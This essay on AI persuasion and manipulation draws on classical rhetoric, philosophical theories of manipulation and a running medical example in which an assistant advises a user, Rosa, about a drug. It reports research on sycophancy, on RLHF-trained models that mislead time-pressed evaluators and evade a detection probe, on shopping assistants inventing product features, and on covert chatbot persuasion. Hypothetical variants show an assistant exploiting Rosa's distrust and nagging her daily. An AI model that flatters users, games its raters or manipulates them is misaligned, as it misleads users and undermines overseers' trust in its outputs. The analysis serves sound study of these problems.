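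How the tailoring works matters more to a definition of fair persuasion than the size of its average effect. An average of 0.43 points could hide a large effect on a few people, such as anxious users whom a system has learned to frighten. A persuader who relies on a buyer's false belief about small cars has also treated him unfairly, even if he doesn't buy one.

### Sycophancy, or flattery that researchers can measure

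AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them whether or not they deserve it. It is close to what Plato meant by flattery and has a similar cause, since developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. As Dönmez and Falenska report, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one.

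In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Adults are better judges than Plato's jury of children, but they too can confuse an answer they enjoy with one that is good for them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants considered a conflict with another person, which in one experiment was a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted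 the model more and were more willing to use it again.

That is how the cook succeeds too. His customers enjoy the meal and come back for more, but they are worse off. It also confirms that user ratings can't detect flattery, because flattery raises them.

A sycophantic model often has no position of its own to promote, but it can still persuade people by strengthening the beliefs they already hold. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

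The experiments also separated the effects of two parts of agreement. The one-sided choice of facts made views more extreme, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the compliments but not the one-sided choice of facts would therefore produce a less pleasant model that still distorted people's opinions.

None of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted covers flattery, though El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list does. Plato's definition is stricter than that list because it condemns agreement that ignores the person's good, even if it contains no compliment. It is also more lenient because it permits deserved praise and comfort. An assistant can tell a student that her proof is correct if it is. A widower who says he should have called the ambulance sooner may need kindness that evening more than an analysis of the timing, and the assistant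 can comfort him as long as it tells him nothing false.

To tell praise from flattery, an evaluator can vary what the user hopes to hear. She gives the assistant the same short story twice, once saying that she wrote it and is proud of it, and once saying that a stranger wrote it. The assistant may reasonably change its tone, but it should list the same faults both times.

### Rosa's variant E: grandchildren and drug companies

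In variant E, the assistant uses two things Rosa told it in earlier conversations. She looks after her grandchildren twice a week, and she doesn't trust drug companies. The assistant still gives both figures, describes the side effects and tells her about the operator's instruction.

The assistant starts with Rosa's grandchildren: "You look after your grandchildren on Tuesdays and Fridays. A stroke could make that impossible." This changes which true reason the assistant emphasises, and the reason is a good one. This reason wouldn't persuade Ken, a neighbour with no grandchildren, to start the drug, but he would agree that it matters to Rosa.

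However, Rosa's grandchildren also give her a reason to worry about the side effects. If she is dizzy, carrying a toddler downstairs could be dangerous. An assistant that connects the stroke to the grandchildren but mentions dizziness only in general terms has tailored only the argument for taking the drug. It should add, "If the drug makes you dizzy, you might need someone else there to carry the little one." It shouldn't say, "Do it for them", because that makes refusing the drug sound like a lack of love, when Rosa could refuse it for their sake too.

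Rosa may also be surprised that the assistant brings up her grandchildren at all, if she mentioned them only when asking for birthday present ideas. The assistant can avoid this by asking, "Is there anything you especially want to be able to keep doing?" Her answer will be more up to date than its memory, and she will have chosen to bring it into the discussion.

Her distrust of drug companies is harder to use fairly. It isn't obviously a bias, since a company that sells a drug has an interest in making it look good. The assistant could respond by raising its standard of proof. For example, if its two figures come from a publicly funded trial, it could tell Rosa so and say where her doctor can find the trial. That would answer her doubt with evidence that Ken would also find useful.

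The assistant could also exploit Rosa's distrust of drug companies by saying, "The big drug companies would rather you took something more expensive, so this is one they don't want you to have." It would then be encouraging Rosa to take the pill to spite the companies. Even if they do prefer to sell more expensive drugs, that isn't evidence that this one is worth the dizziness.

Suppose that Ken, who admires the drug companies, asks the same assistant about the same drug. It tells him, "One of the world's best companies has made this for decades, so you're in good hands." The assistant has treated the companies as villains for Rosa and as experts for Ken, and made the same recommendation to both. An evaluator who saw only Rosa's conversation could easily miss this, because each message sounds natural on its own.

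A fair assistant would tell both Rosa and Ken who paid for the trial. If the drug's maker did, Rosa needs to know that even though it may put her off, and so does Ken, who might never have thought to ask.

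## Purpose: what makes a persuader a sophist

An assistant that blames drug companies to one user and praises them to another seems willing to say whatever persuades. Most people would call a person who argued like that a sophist. Aristotle reserved the word for people who choose to argue dishonestly, and it isn't obvious that a language model chooses anything.

### Ability and choice

Aristotle compares rhetoric with dialectic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a method for attacking and defending claims by question and answer. A good dialectician has to recognise arguments that only seem valid, so he could also use them to cheat. Aristotle says that a sophist differs from a dialectician by choice and not by ability.

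Aristotle adds that public speaking has no such pair of names. People call a speaker a rhetorician whether he relies on his knowledge of the art or chooses to mislead, so nobody can tell from the title whether he is honest.

The ability to argue both sides helps a speaker understand the facts and answer unfair opponents, and it is also a form of self-defence. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to be ashamed of losing a fight but not of losing an argument, since speech is more distinctively human than strength. He admits that people can misuse this ability, but thinks the same is true of every good thing except virtue. Quintilian later gave the example of the philosopher Carneades, who argued at Rome for justice one day and against it the next, but was not an unjust man.

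A model is not a sophist just because it can write strong cases for and against a new tax. A student preparing for a debate may need both cases. When researchers tell a model to promote a conspiracy theory, they learn mainly what it can do. To learn what it tends to do, they also need to see how it answers someone who asks whether the theory is true.

### Belief without knowledge

Plato was more suspicious of the ability itself. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates distinguishes persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces only belief. A teacher of arithmetic persuades her pupils that seven and five make twelve, and they then know it. An orator can make a jury believe that a man acted unjustly, but he can't teach a large crowd about justice in the short time he has.

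Gorgias, the sophist in the dialogue, is proud of this power. He says he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when his brother couldn't. Those patients may have been better off, but only the brother's medical knowledge protected them, since Gorgias could presumably have talked them into a useless operation just as easily.

Rosa can't become a heart specialist during a chat either, so she would fail a strict version of Plato's standard whatever the assistant told her. But she can understand the few facts her decision depends on and, unlike a crowd, she can ask questions until she does.

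Gorgias defends teachers of rhetoric by comparing them to boxing coaches, who aren't to blame if a pupil goes home and hits his father. An AI developer might make the same defense when an operator misuses its model. The comparison is generous to the developer, because its model does the persuading for the operator, whereas a coach only teaches the pupil to box.

Many modern scholars think the sophists deserve a better reputation. *Sophists, The*, an encyclopedia article, traces this view especially to George Grote's *History of Greece* (1850), which presented them as effective teachers of valuable political skills. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* says that treating them as mere cheats is too simple, because they made original contributions to Western thought. Even Plato may have been less hostile than he seems. His characters denounce sophists as a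 class, but the *Introduction* to a Cambridge book on the subject notes that he portrays individual sophists with some respect for their intelligence and good manners.

*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) defends the older view that the sophists cared about persuading people whether or not their conclusions were true. Its evidence includes a passage in Plato's *Protagoras* where Protagoras says he owes his fame to his skill in verbal contests. This is weak evidence, because people can become famous for winning contests without cheating, as chess champions do. Aristotle's definition doesn't depend on the history, since it counts anyone who deliberately uses apparent proof as a sophist, even if Protagoras never did.

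### Why a good purpose isn't enough

If a bad choice makes someone a sophist, a good purpose might seem to excuse a speaker. Quintilian wrote that judges "often have to be tricked to prevent them falling into error", and saw no disgrace in this if the motive was good.

Quintilian's examples start with lies that most people would accept, such as comforting a sick child or sending an assassin the wrong way. In court, he says, an orator may lie if the judge would otherwise punish a man for doing something right, and may defend a plainly guilty general if the state can't win a war without him. Quintilian says we should consider the speaker's reason and purpose as well as the kind of case he defends.

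The assassin has no right to know where his victim is hiding, but a judge has a right to the facts of the case. An orator who conceals the general's guilt has decided for himself that the war matters more than the law, and has denied the judge the chance to disagree. If his argument is good, he could make it openly by saying that the general is guilty but the city needs him.

In giving this permission, Quintilian also assumes that the speaker knows better than the listener. He says there would be little need for eloquence if all judges were philosophers. The company behind Rosa's assistant may know more about strokes than she does, but it doesn't know how much dizziness would bother her.

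Suppose a health service sincerely wants more people to take a drug, and has its assistant say that the drug helps 20 people in 100 when it actually helps 2. Some users who would sensibly have refused the drug now take it. This misleads more people than an orator who misjudges a case before one court, because the assistant gives the false figure to everyone who asks.

### Sophistry that nobody chose

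Language models can also learn to mislead people without anyone having a bad purpose. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. But a busy rater may give a high rating to an answer that merely looks right.

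Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this implication in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one learned from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the programming model for any program that passed two simple tests, to imitate a hurried human check.

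People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more if they judged correctly. They approved 6 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs produced after the training, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
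| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing statistics, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less, so the problem came from the reward rather than from this kind of training in itself.

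Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry". Aristotle would consider this a contradiction in terms, because for him a sophist chooses to deceive. But the evaluators read much the same arguments that a sophist would have given them.

The unintended kind may also be harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that the probe's failure to transfer from one task to another doesn't prove that the RLHF model has no internal sign of its errors.

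A later study looked for such a sign by comparing what a model asserts with what it seems to believe. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. Their "Bullshit Index" is:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. If a model asserts the statements it rates as probable, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because it has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it, so *r* is near −1. The index is near 1 only if the model's assertions are nearly uncorrelated with those probabilities.

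Liang and colleagues tested shopping assistants whose customers wanted a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. When one model had information that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index rose by 0.285. The model apparently still represented the truth fairly well, but its claims to customers depended on the truth less.

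Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, became the most harmful of the four tactics studied, judged by how well shoppers chose. The results for particular tactics are less certain than those for false claims about features, because human readers often disagreed about which tactics a message contained.

These experiments used small models that are now old, and newer training can greatly reduce related faults. Meta changed only the later stages of training between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that the newer version agreed sycophantically with users about a tenth as often. However, the internal components that sycophancy shares with lying had hardly changed, so an evaluator can't assume the better behaviour will survive the next update.

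The ratings themselves remain a problem. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who doesn't look up references will also reward a fake one as much as a real one, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out. Developers can also produce flattery by rewarding a different trait. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth made models more sycophantic and less accurate.

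### What could replace choice

Some machines do come close to choosing sophistry. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* describes the "lying machine", a 2010 program that keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its audience believes. It reasons correctly about the world, predicts the mistakes people are likely to make, and can use those predictions to offer them a fallacious argument they are likely to accept. An engineer can inspect both sets of beliefs and see the deception. A language model has no such separate records, so an evaluator needs something else to examine. The table compares three candidates.

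| Candidate | What an evaluator can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's intention | instructions to the model, company emails | tactics that nobody intended |
| The training objective | what the developer rewarded | whether a particular message is fair |
| The selection process | the drafts, their scores and the rule for picking one | selection that happens inside the model |

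The operator's intention matters most when someone uses a model as a tool, such as a fraudster who has it write to his victims. Instructions can also affect honesty in less obvious ways. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user and a company with its own interests, the share of one model's answers that contained unsupported claims rose by 26.1 percentage points. But even an operator who sincerely wants happy customers may end up with a shopping assistant that invents product features.

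The training objective explains that result better. If a developer rewards a model for earning approval, an evaluator knows to look for answers that please people without being true. This doesn't make every answer dishonest, since a correct answer can also earn approval.

The selection process comes closest to Aristotle's idea of choice, because it explains why a person received one message rather than another. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, the software that picked each reply scored the drafts for persuasiveness but not for truth. When a model writes only one answer, there are no alternative drafts to inspect, so an evaluator must rely on the model's training and its behavior across many conversations.

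### Klenk's indifference account

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation in a way that makes the reason for selecting a message decisive. On his account, influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- It aims at a particular effect on someone.
- The aim of revealing reasons to that person doesn't explain why the influencer used this method.

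Revealing reasons means showing people why they should believe or do something. A manipulator does not care whether their methods do this and uses whatever is effective.

A persuader's aim can be a function instead of a conscious intention, so the account applies to machines. For example, a video site's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching. It may offer someone an extremist video because similar viewers kept watching it, regardless of whether he has any reason to watch it.

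A manipulator needn't intend to deceive anyone either. A fraudster who poses as a woman's son in trouble wants her money, and would tell her the truth if that worked as well. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin that involves no deception. Adams wants a promotion, and his rival is a recovering alcoholic. He keeps offering her drinks and makes no secret of why, until she relapses and loses the promotion to him.

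Klenk's account clearly covers a model rewarded for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' software picked drafts only for their effect, so by this account even a completely accurate draft would be manipulative. In another of Gorin's cases, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk accepts that she is also manipulating them, because she cares only about whether her tactics work.

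This may seem to condemn any speaker who is careless about reasons, even if what they say is accurate. Suppose a tired pharmacist reads a patient a correct leaflet about his tablets and doesn't care whether he follows it. She could do her job better, but few people would call her a manipulator.

Klenk can reply that his account doesn't cover the pharmacist, because she isn't trying to get the patient to do anything, and the people who wrote the leaflet chose its words to inform him. Klenk originally called manipulation "careless" influence, but he changed the word to "indifferent" because readers pictured someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

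That reply doesn't help with the politician. If her arguments are true, complete and easy to check, the voters can examine and reject them, so she has persuaded the voters rationally, whatever her motive. They have good reason to distrust her next speech, but it is hard to say how this one wronged them.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, admits that his account might make all generative AI count as manipulative, which would make it useless for separating good systems from bad ones. He suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had been trying to reveal reasons. A difference is a sign of manipulation. This comparison would clear the politician's speech if an honest candidate would have given the same one, even though Klenk's definition condemns it. The comparison is a better guide than the definition for judging a single message.

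### Rosa's variant G: selected for effect

In variant G, Rosa receives the same words as in the base version, and only the reason she receives them is different. The operator's software tried 40 messages on earlier users and kept the one after which the most people started the drug.

This message is manipulative by Klenk's definition, but his comparison gives a different answer, because an assistant trying to inform Rosa could have sent her the same words. She can examine and reject them as easily as before, so the message treats her fairly. The assistant could also tell her that the operator picked this wording because it got the most people to start.

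The process is still unsafe, because the most persuasive draft was accurate only by luck. If a draft that left out the side effects had persuaded one more person in 100, the software would have sent it to Rosa instead.

Removing every inaccurate draft first wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose two drafts contain the same true facts, and the operator asks earlier readers what they remember. The figures are invented.

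| Draft | Started the drug | Could name the side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects in the middle of a long paragraph | 44 in 100 | 31 in 100 |
| Side effects next to the benefit | 38 in 100 | 86 in 100 |

Software that counts only how many people start the drug will choose the first draft, while an operator trying to reveal reasons would choose the second. By comparing these choices, an evaluator can find a difference that a fact-check would miss, using the operator's records and without knowing what anyone intended. The operator may still count how many people start the drug, as long as that number doesn't decide which message Rosa gets.

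## Philosophical theories of manipulation compared with the rhetorical tests

Klenk's indifference account is one of several theories of manipulation that philosophers have proposed since the late 1970s. Philosophers usually test a definition by looking for clear cases of manipulation that it excludes or innocent acts that it includes. Five other theories have attracted much of the discussion. Each explains some cases well, and comparing them with the rhetorical tests shows where the two traditions agree and where one covers something the other omits.

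### Bypassing reason

The simplest theory is that manipulation changes what people do without engaging their reasoning. If a cinema could make customers buy cola by flashing a message too briefly for them to notice, almost everyone would call that manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that subliminal advertising probably doesn't work this way, and that ordinary tactics such as guilt trips don't completely bypass reasoning. A son who cancels his holiday out of guilt, for example, has still thought about the decision.

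A weaker version of the theory says that manipulators either bypass people's reasoning or subvert it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, tries three meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each:

- **Creating a state of mind that prevents good reasoning.** Officials do this when they frighten the public into accepting a security law. But suppose a doctor doesn't want to give a costly treatment to a dying woman of 90. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, not that 90% do, and she turns it down. He has caused no panic, only used a flaw in her reasoning that was already there.
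- **Stopping people's reasoning from serving their own aims.** This covers the woman of 90, who wanted every possible treatment. But a doctor could use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient choose what she would choose when well.
- **Leading people away from what they have good reason to do.** Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her nothing but honest, sensible advice until then. He has to leave the country early and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along.

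The last case is a problem for any theory based only on the quality of the reasons. An evaluator using the rhetorical tests can deal with it by judging the advice separately from the adviser. His advice was real proof, so his friend was right to accept it. But the goodwill he displayed was false, which is the same fault as the invented identities on r/ChangeMyView. The evaluator couldn't discover this from the transcript and would need to know about his plan.

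The same distinction helps with another of Gorin's examples, a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. Gorin calls this manipulation, but Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca would let an atheist quote Scripture to persuade a church to open a shelter. Both judgments can be right, because the atheist can say "your own scriptures tell you to house strangers" without pretending to believe them, whereas the candidate wants voters to think he shares their faith.

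### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, define manipulation as covertly subverting another person's power to decide. In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they explain that influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They think manipulation works by exploiting people's weaknesses, so their theory overlaps with the bias-exploitation account. Under their definition, manipulation doesn't require anyone to end up with a false belief.

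One of their examples is Uber. When drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes told them they were, say, $10 away from earning $330. Drivers could see the message, and it may well have been true. They were less likely to realise that the target was arbitrary, or that the company was using people's attachment to goals to keep them driving.

The theory that manipulation must be hidden has trouble with tactics that people notice. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips seem manipulative even when their targets know exactly what is going on, and they can still work. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone hides neither her method nor what she wants.

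Hiddenness may still be useful as a warning sign. Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. One way to apply the test is to ask whether a message would still work if its target knew exactly how and why the speaker chose it. The mechanic with the worn brake pad could explain his whole method without losing the sale. Uber's message would probably lose some of its force if it added that the company picked the number to keep the driver on the road.

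### An eight-week test of hidden persuasion

If hidden influence is the most dangerous kind, a chatbot with a secret agenda should worry us more than one that argues openly. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla compared the two in the field experiment they report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

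- **Hidden persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It could raise UBI at most once in a conversation, briefly, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- **No persuasion.** People used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- **Open persuasion.** People used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot plainly argued against their view of UBI.

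The eight weeks of hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers counted answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes, hidden persuasion changed the result by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

People could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they still changed their minds. They rated its intent to persuade 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control group rated that of a chatbot discussing autumn. Covertness is therefore a poor measure of danger. An evaluator who looked only for secret agendas would have flagged the weaker chatbot and passed the open one, which had ten times the effect.

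We can't conclude that hiding persuasion makes it weak, because the hidden and open conversations also differed in other ways. Four in ten people in the hidden group never had a conversation that mentioned UBI. When the chatbot did raise it, its sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. The differences in length and timing matter even for people who did hear the hidden arguments, whose views moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations.

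An earlier pilot by Velez and colleagues suggests that opportunity matters a lot. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect on UBI, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The agenda was just as secret as in the UBI experiment, but participants were already discussing the subject the chatbot was told to argue about. Rosa gives her assistant the same opportunity when she asks about the drug, so the small effect on UBI shouldn't reassure her much.

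Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is better evidence of how concealment affects persuasion, because only the disclosure varied. The fullest disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect. Hiding an aim can therefore make a conversation more persuasive, though many attempts at hidden persuasion never lead to a real conversation.

These numbers are relevant to how much harm hidden persuasion does, but they can't settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two common explanations, besides harm, of why manipulation is wrong. It may undermine people's autonomy, or it may treat them as devices to operate instead of people to reason with. The field experiment measured neither. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so evidence of manipulation would not be enough to show a loss of autonomy.

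Consent also matters. The participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Suppose instead that an ordinary user asks a commercial assistant for help with her household budget, and it covertly promotes a policy that the company favours. She can object even if it didn't change her mind, because the assistant wasn't working only for her. Likewise, a large effect doesn't make open persuasion wrong, since the open chatbot may have changed minds by arguing well.

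### Trickery and apparent proof

According to another group of theories, manipulation is a broader form of deception. A liar gives people a false belief, while a manipulator may also give them misplaced fear, undeserved guilt or a bad reason.

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". This is very close to Aristotle's apparent enthymeme. The main difference is that Mills's manipulator knows the reasons are bad. Aristotle judged the argument separately from the speaker's choice, which is easier to apply to AI. An evaluator can say that an invented claim about dementia gives Rosa only apparent proof, then investigate whether the model had any sign that the claim was false.

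Robert Noggle proposed a wider theory in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells too much on something less relevant. Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* fits this theory, since he tricks Othello into false beliefs and into suspicion and rage that his wife has done nothing to justify.

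Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives no standard for when an emotion is appropriate, so Iago could follow its advice on anger as written. Noggle's norms supply that standard. Noggle's norm for attention is also useful because variant B could violate it even if all fourteen of its claims about strokes are true. It would do so if those claims kept Rosa from thinking about dizziness, which she needs to consider when deciding.

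Anne Barnhill adopted a similar theory in 2014, but added that the faults must be ones that typically go against the person's interests, or are likely to. Under this theory, a coach who makes a nervous runner a little overconfident before a race could be found not to have manipulated the runner.

These philosophers disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's version, manipulators try to make people fall short of the manipulators' own standards. A man who believes a false rumour about a vaccine and terrifies his neighbour with it is therefore not manipulating her. Jason Hanna would judge her fear by the facts. Hanna's version is easier to apply to an AI, because checking whether a vaccine is dangerous is easier than finding out what a language model believes about it. Barnhill suspects that people use the word "manipulation" both ways.

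The main objection to trickery theories is that some manipulation doesn't trick anyone. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he has cooked. She may believe nothing false, and her alarm may be appropriate.

### Pressure, and a gap in the relevance test

The theory that manipulation is pressure clearly covers both the husband's threat and Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient, who takes a drug because refusing would upset his doctor. On this theory, influence ranges from rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, to coercion, which applies so much that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. Manipulation lies in between, making refusal awkward or unpleasant but not unthinkable.

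Iago is the obvious counterexample to the theory that all manipulation is pressure. He puts no pressure on Othello, who thinks a friend is reluctantly confiding in him. Most supporters of the theory therefore say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. They then have to explain why pressure and trickery both count as manipulation.

Noggle (2025) now explains all manipulation as making people commit a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty mental state, while pressure makes them act against their better judgement. But some people who give in to pressure seem to make no mistake. A father who buys his child an ice cream after an hour of whining may have sensibly judged that peace is worth the money.

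The rhetorical tests are also weakest at judging pressure, because they were designed to judge what a speaker offers as proof. Suppose a man tells his sister, "If you don't lend me your car, I won't speak to you for a month." The threat passes the relevance test because it gives her a reason to lend him the car.

A court would avoid this result by considering only whether the defendant is guilty. A threat against a juror's family gives him a powerful reason to acquit, but it isn't evidence of innocence. The relevance test therefore needs another condition, that a penalty doesn't count as a reason if the speaker attaches it to refusal in order to win agreement. With this condition, the test rejects the brother's threat because the threat has nothing to do with whether he needs the car or drives safely.

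That verdict is correct but incomplete. A digression about the weather would also be irrelevant, but his sister objects to the threat because he is using their relationship against her. The pressure theory explains her complaint better.

### Rosa's variant F: every day

In variant F, Rosa receives the base version of the message and says she wants to think about it. The assistant then brings up the drug every day, whatever she has asked about, and sounds disappointed that she hasn't started. When she asks for a soup recipe, it adds, "Still no tablets? I'd so hoped you would have begun by now." On the tenth day she starts taking them so that the assistant will stop asking.

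This closely resembles the case of the upset doctor. Rosa is no more convinced than she was on the first day and is giving in to someone else's displeasure. However, a patient has reason to worry about annoying a doctor he depends on. Nobody has shown that an assistant can be disappointed, so besides applying pressure, it is probably displaying a feeling it doesn't have.

The amount of pressure depends on what happens when Rosa objects. If one request ends the daily messages, she can escape it easily. If the operator has programmed the assistant to keep sending them, and she relies on it for her calendar and shopping, refusing becomes a daily nuisance.

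The disappointment clearly fails the relevance test, but the repetition is harder to judge. A message that says only "This drug prevents a stroke or heart attack in 2 people in 100 like you" would pass by itself on any of the ten days. An evaluator has to read the messages together and ask what the tenth adds to the first. If the tenth gives Rosa no new reason, it is outside the subject, because it still pushes her towards the drug. A daily reminder that she asked for after deciding to take the tablets would be fine.

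Suppose instead that the assistant brought Rosa a new and relevant piece of evidence every day after she had asked it to stop, but without expressing disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses such behavior and concludes that it is excessive but doesn't seem to be manipulation. The operator should stop the assistant from pestering Rosa, but the reasons it gave her would still be real.

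### Interfering with a person's reasons

Massimo Renzo's 2025 theory covers both Iago and the daily messages. He says manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Taking the drug may be a good choice for Rosa, but in variant F she takes it to stop the messages, not because of what it does.

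Renzo rejects the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. The daily messages succeed only because Rosa can reason that starting the drug will bring her some peace. He thinks this is part of what makes the messages wrong, because the operator is using her ability to make decisions for its own purposes. In 2018, Gorin suggested a related definition of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages anyone's ability to reason.

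It is hard to say which reasons count. If Rosa's reasons are the facts about the drug, an assistant that withholds her starting risk interferes with them. If they are her beliefs, an assistant can rely on her mistaken belief that she will almost certainly have a stroke and still claim to be helping her follow her reasons. Renzo's theory also has trouble with the man who gives his friend two months of honest advice to prepare for a lie, because she responds to her reasons perfectly well throughout.

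Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation can cover every case. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each absent from some examples. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation: Charting the field*, leave open whether such a definition exists, but think manipulation is worth studying anyway. They borrow a comparison with geologists, who study mountains without an exact rule for distinguishing them from hills.

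In such cases, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that provokes the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem, rather than arguing about whether to call the influence manipulation. Rhetoric is well suited to this because it already sorts such features into argument, emotion and character.

### Verdicts on Rosa's seven variants

The table applies five theories and the combined rhetorical tests to Rosa's variants. A message fails the combined tests if it does any of the following:

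- it pushes her with something irrelevant
- it gives her only apparent proof, including by leaving out a fact she needs
- it arouses a feeling that doesn't fit the facts
- it displays competence or goodwill that isn't real
- it adapts the case in a way that an informed outsider would think unfair to her

The bias-exploitation column uses El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which also covers misrepresentation. Several of the theories require an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether software can have one. Some say software can manipulate only in a looser sense. In this comparison, the operator's instructions and the rule for selecting messages stand in for the assistant's intentions.

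"Yes" means the variant counts as manipulative or, in the last column, fails the tests. "Open" means the answer depends on a detail the case doesn't specify.

| Variant | Bias exploitation | Covert influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference | Rhetorical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "cuts your risk by a fifth" | open | open | open | no | open | open |
| B: 25 claims, two false, no side effects | yes | yes | open | no | yes | yes |
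| C: vivid stroke, with the figures | open | no | open | no | open | open |
| C: "every night", without the figures | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D: "patients like you" | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| E: her distrust of drug companies | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| F: daily messages and disappointment | yes | no | open | yes | yes | yes |
| G: base version, selected for effect | no | open | no | no | yes | no |

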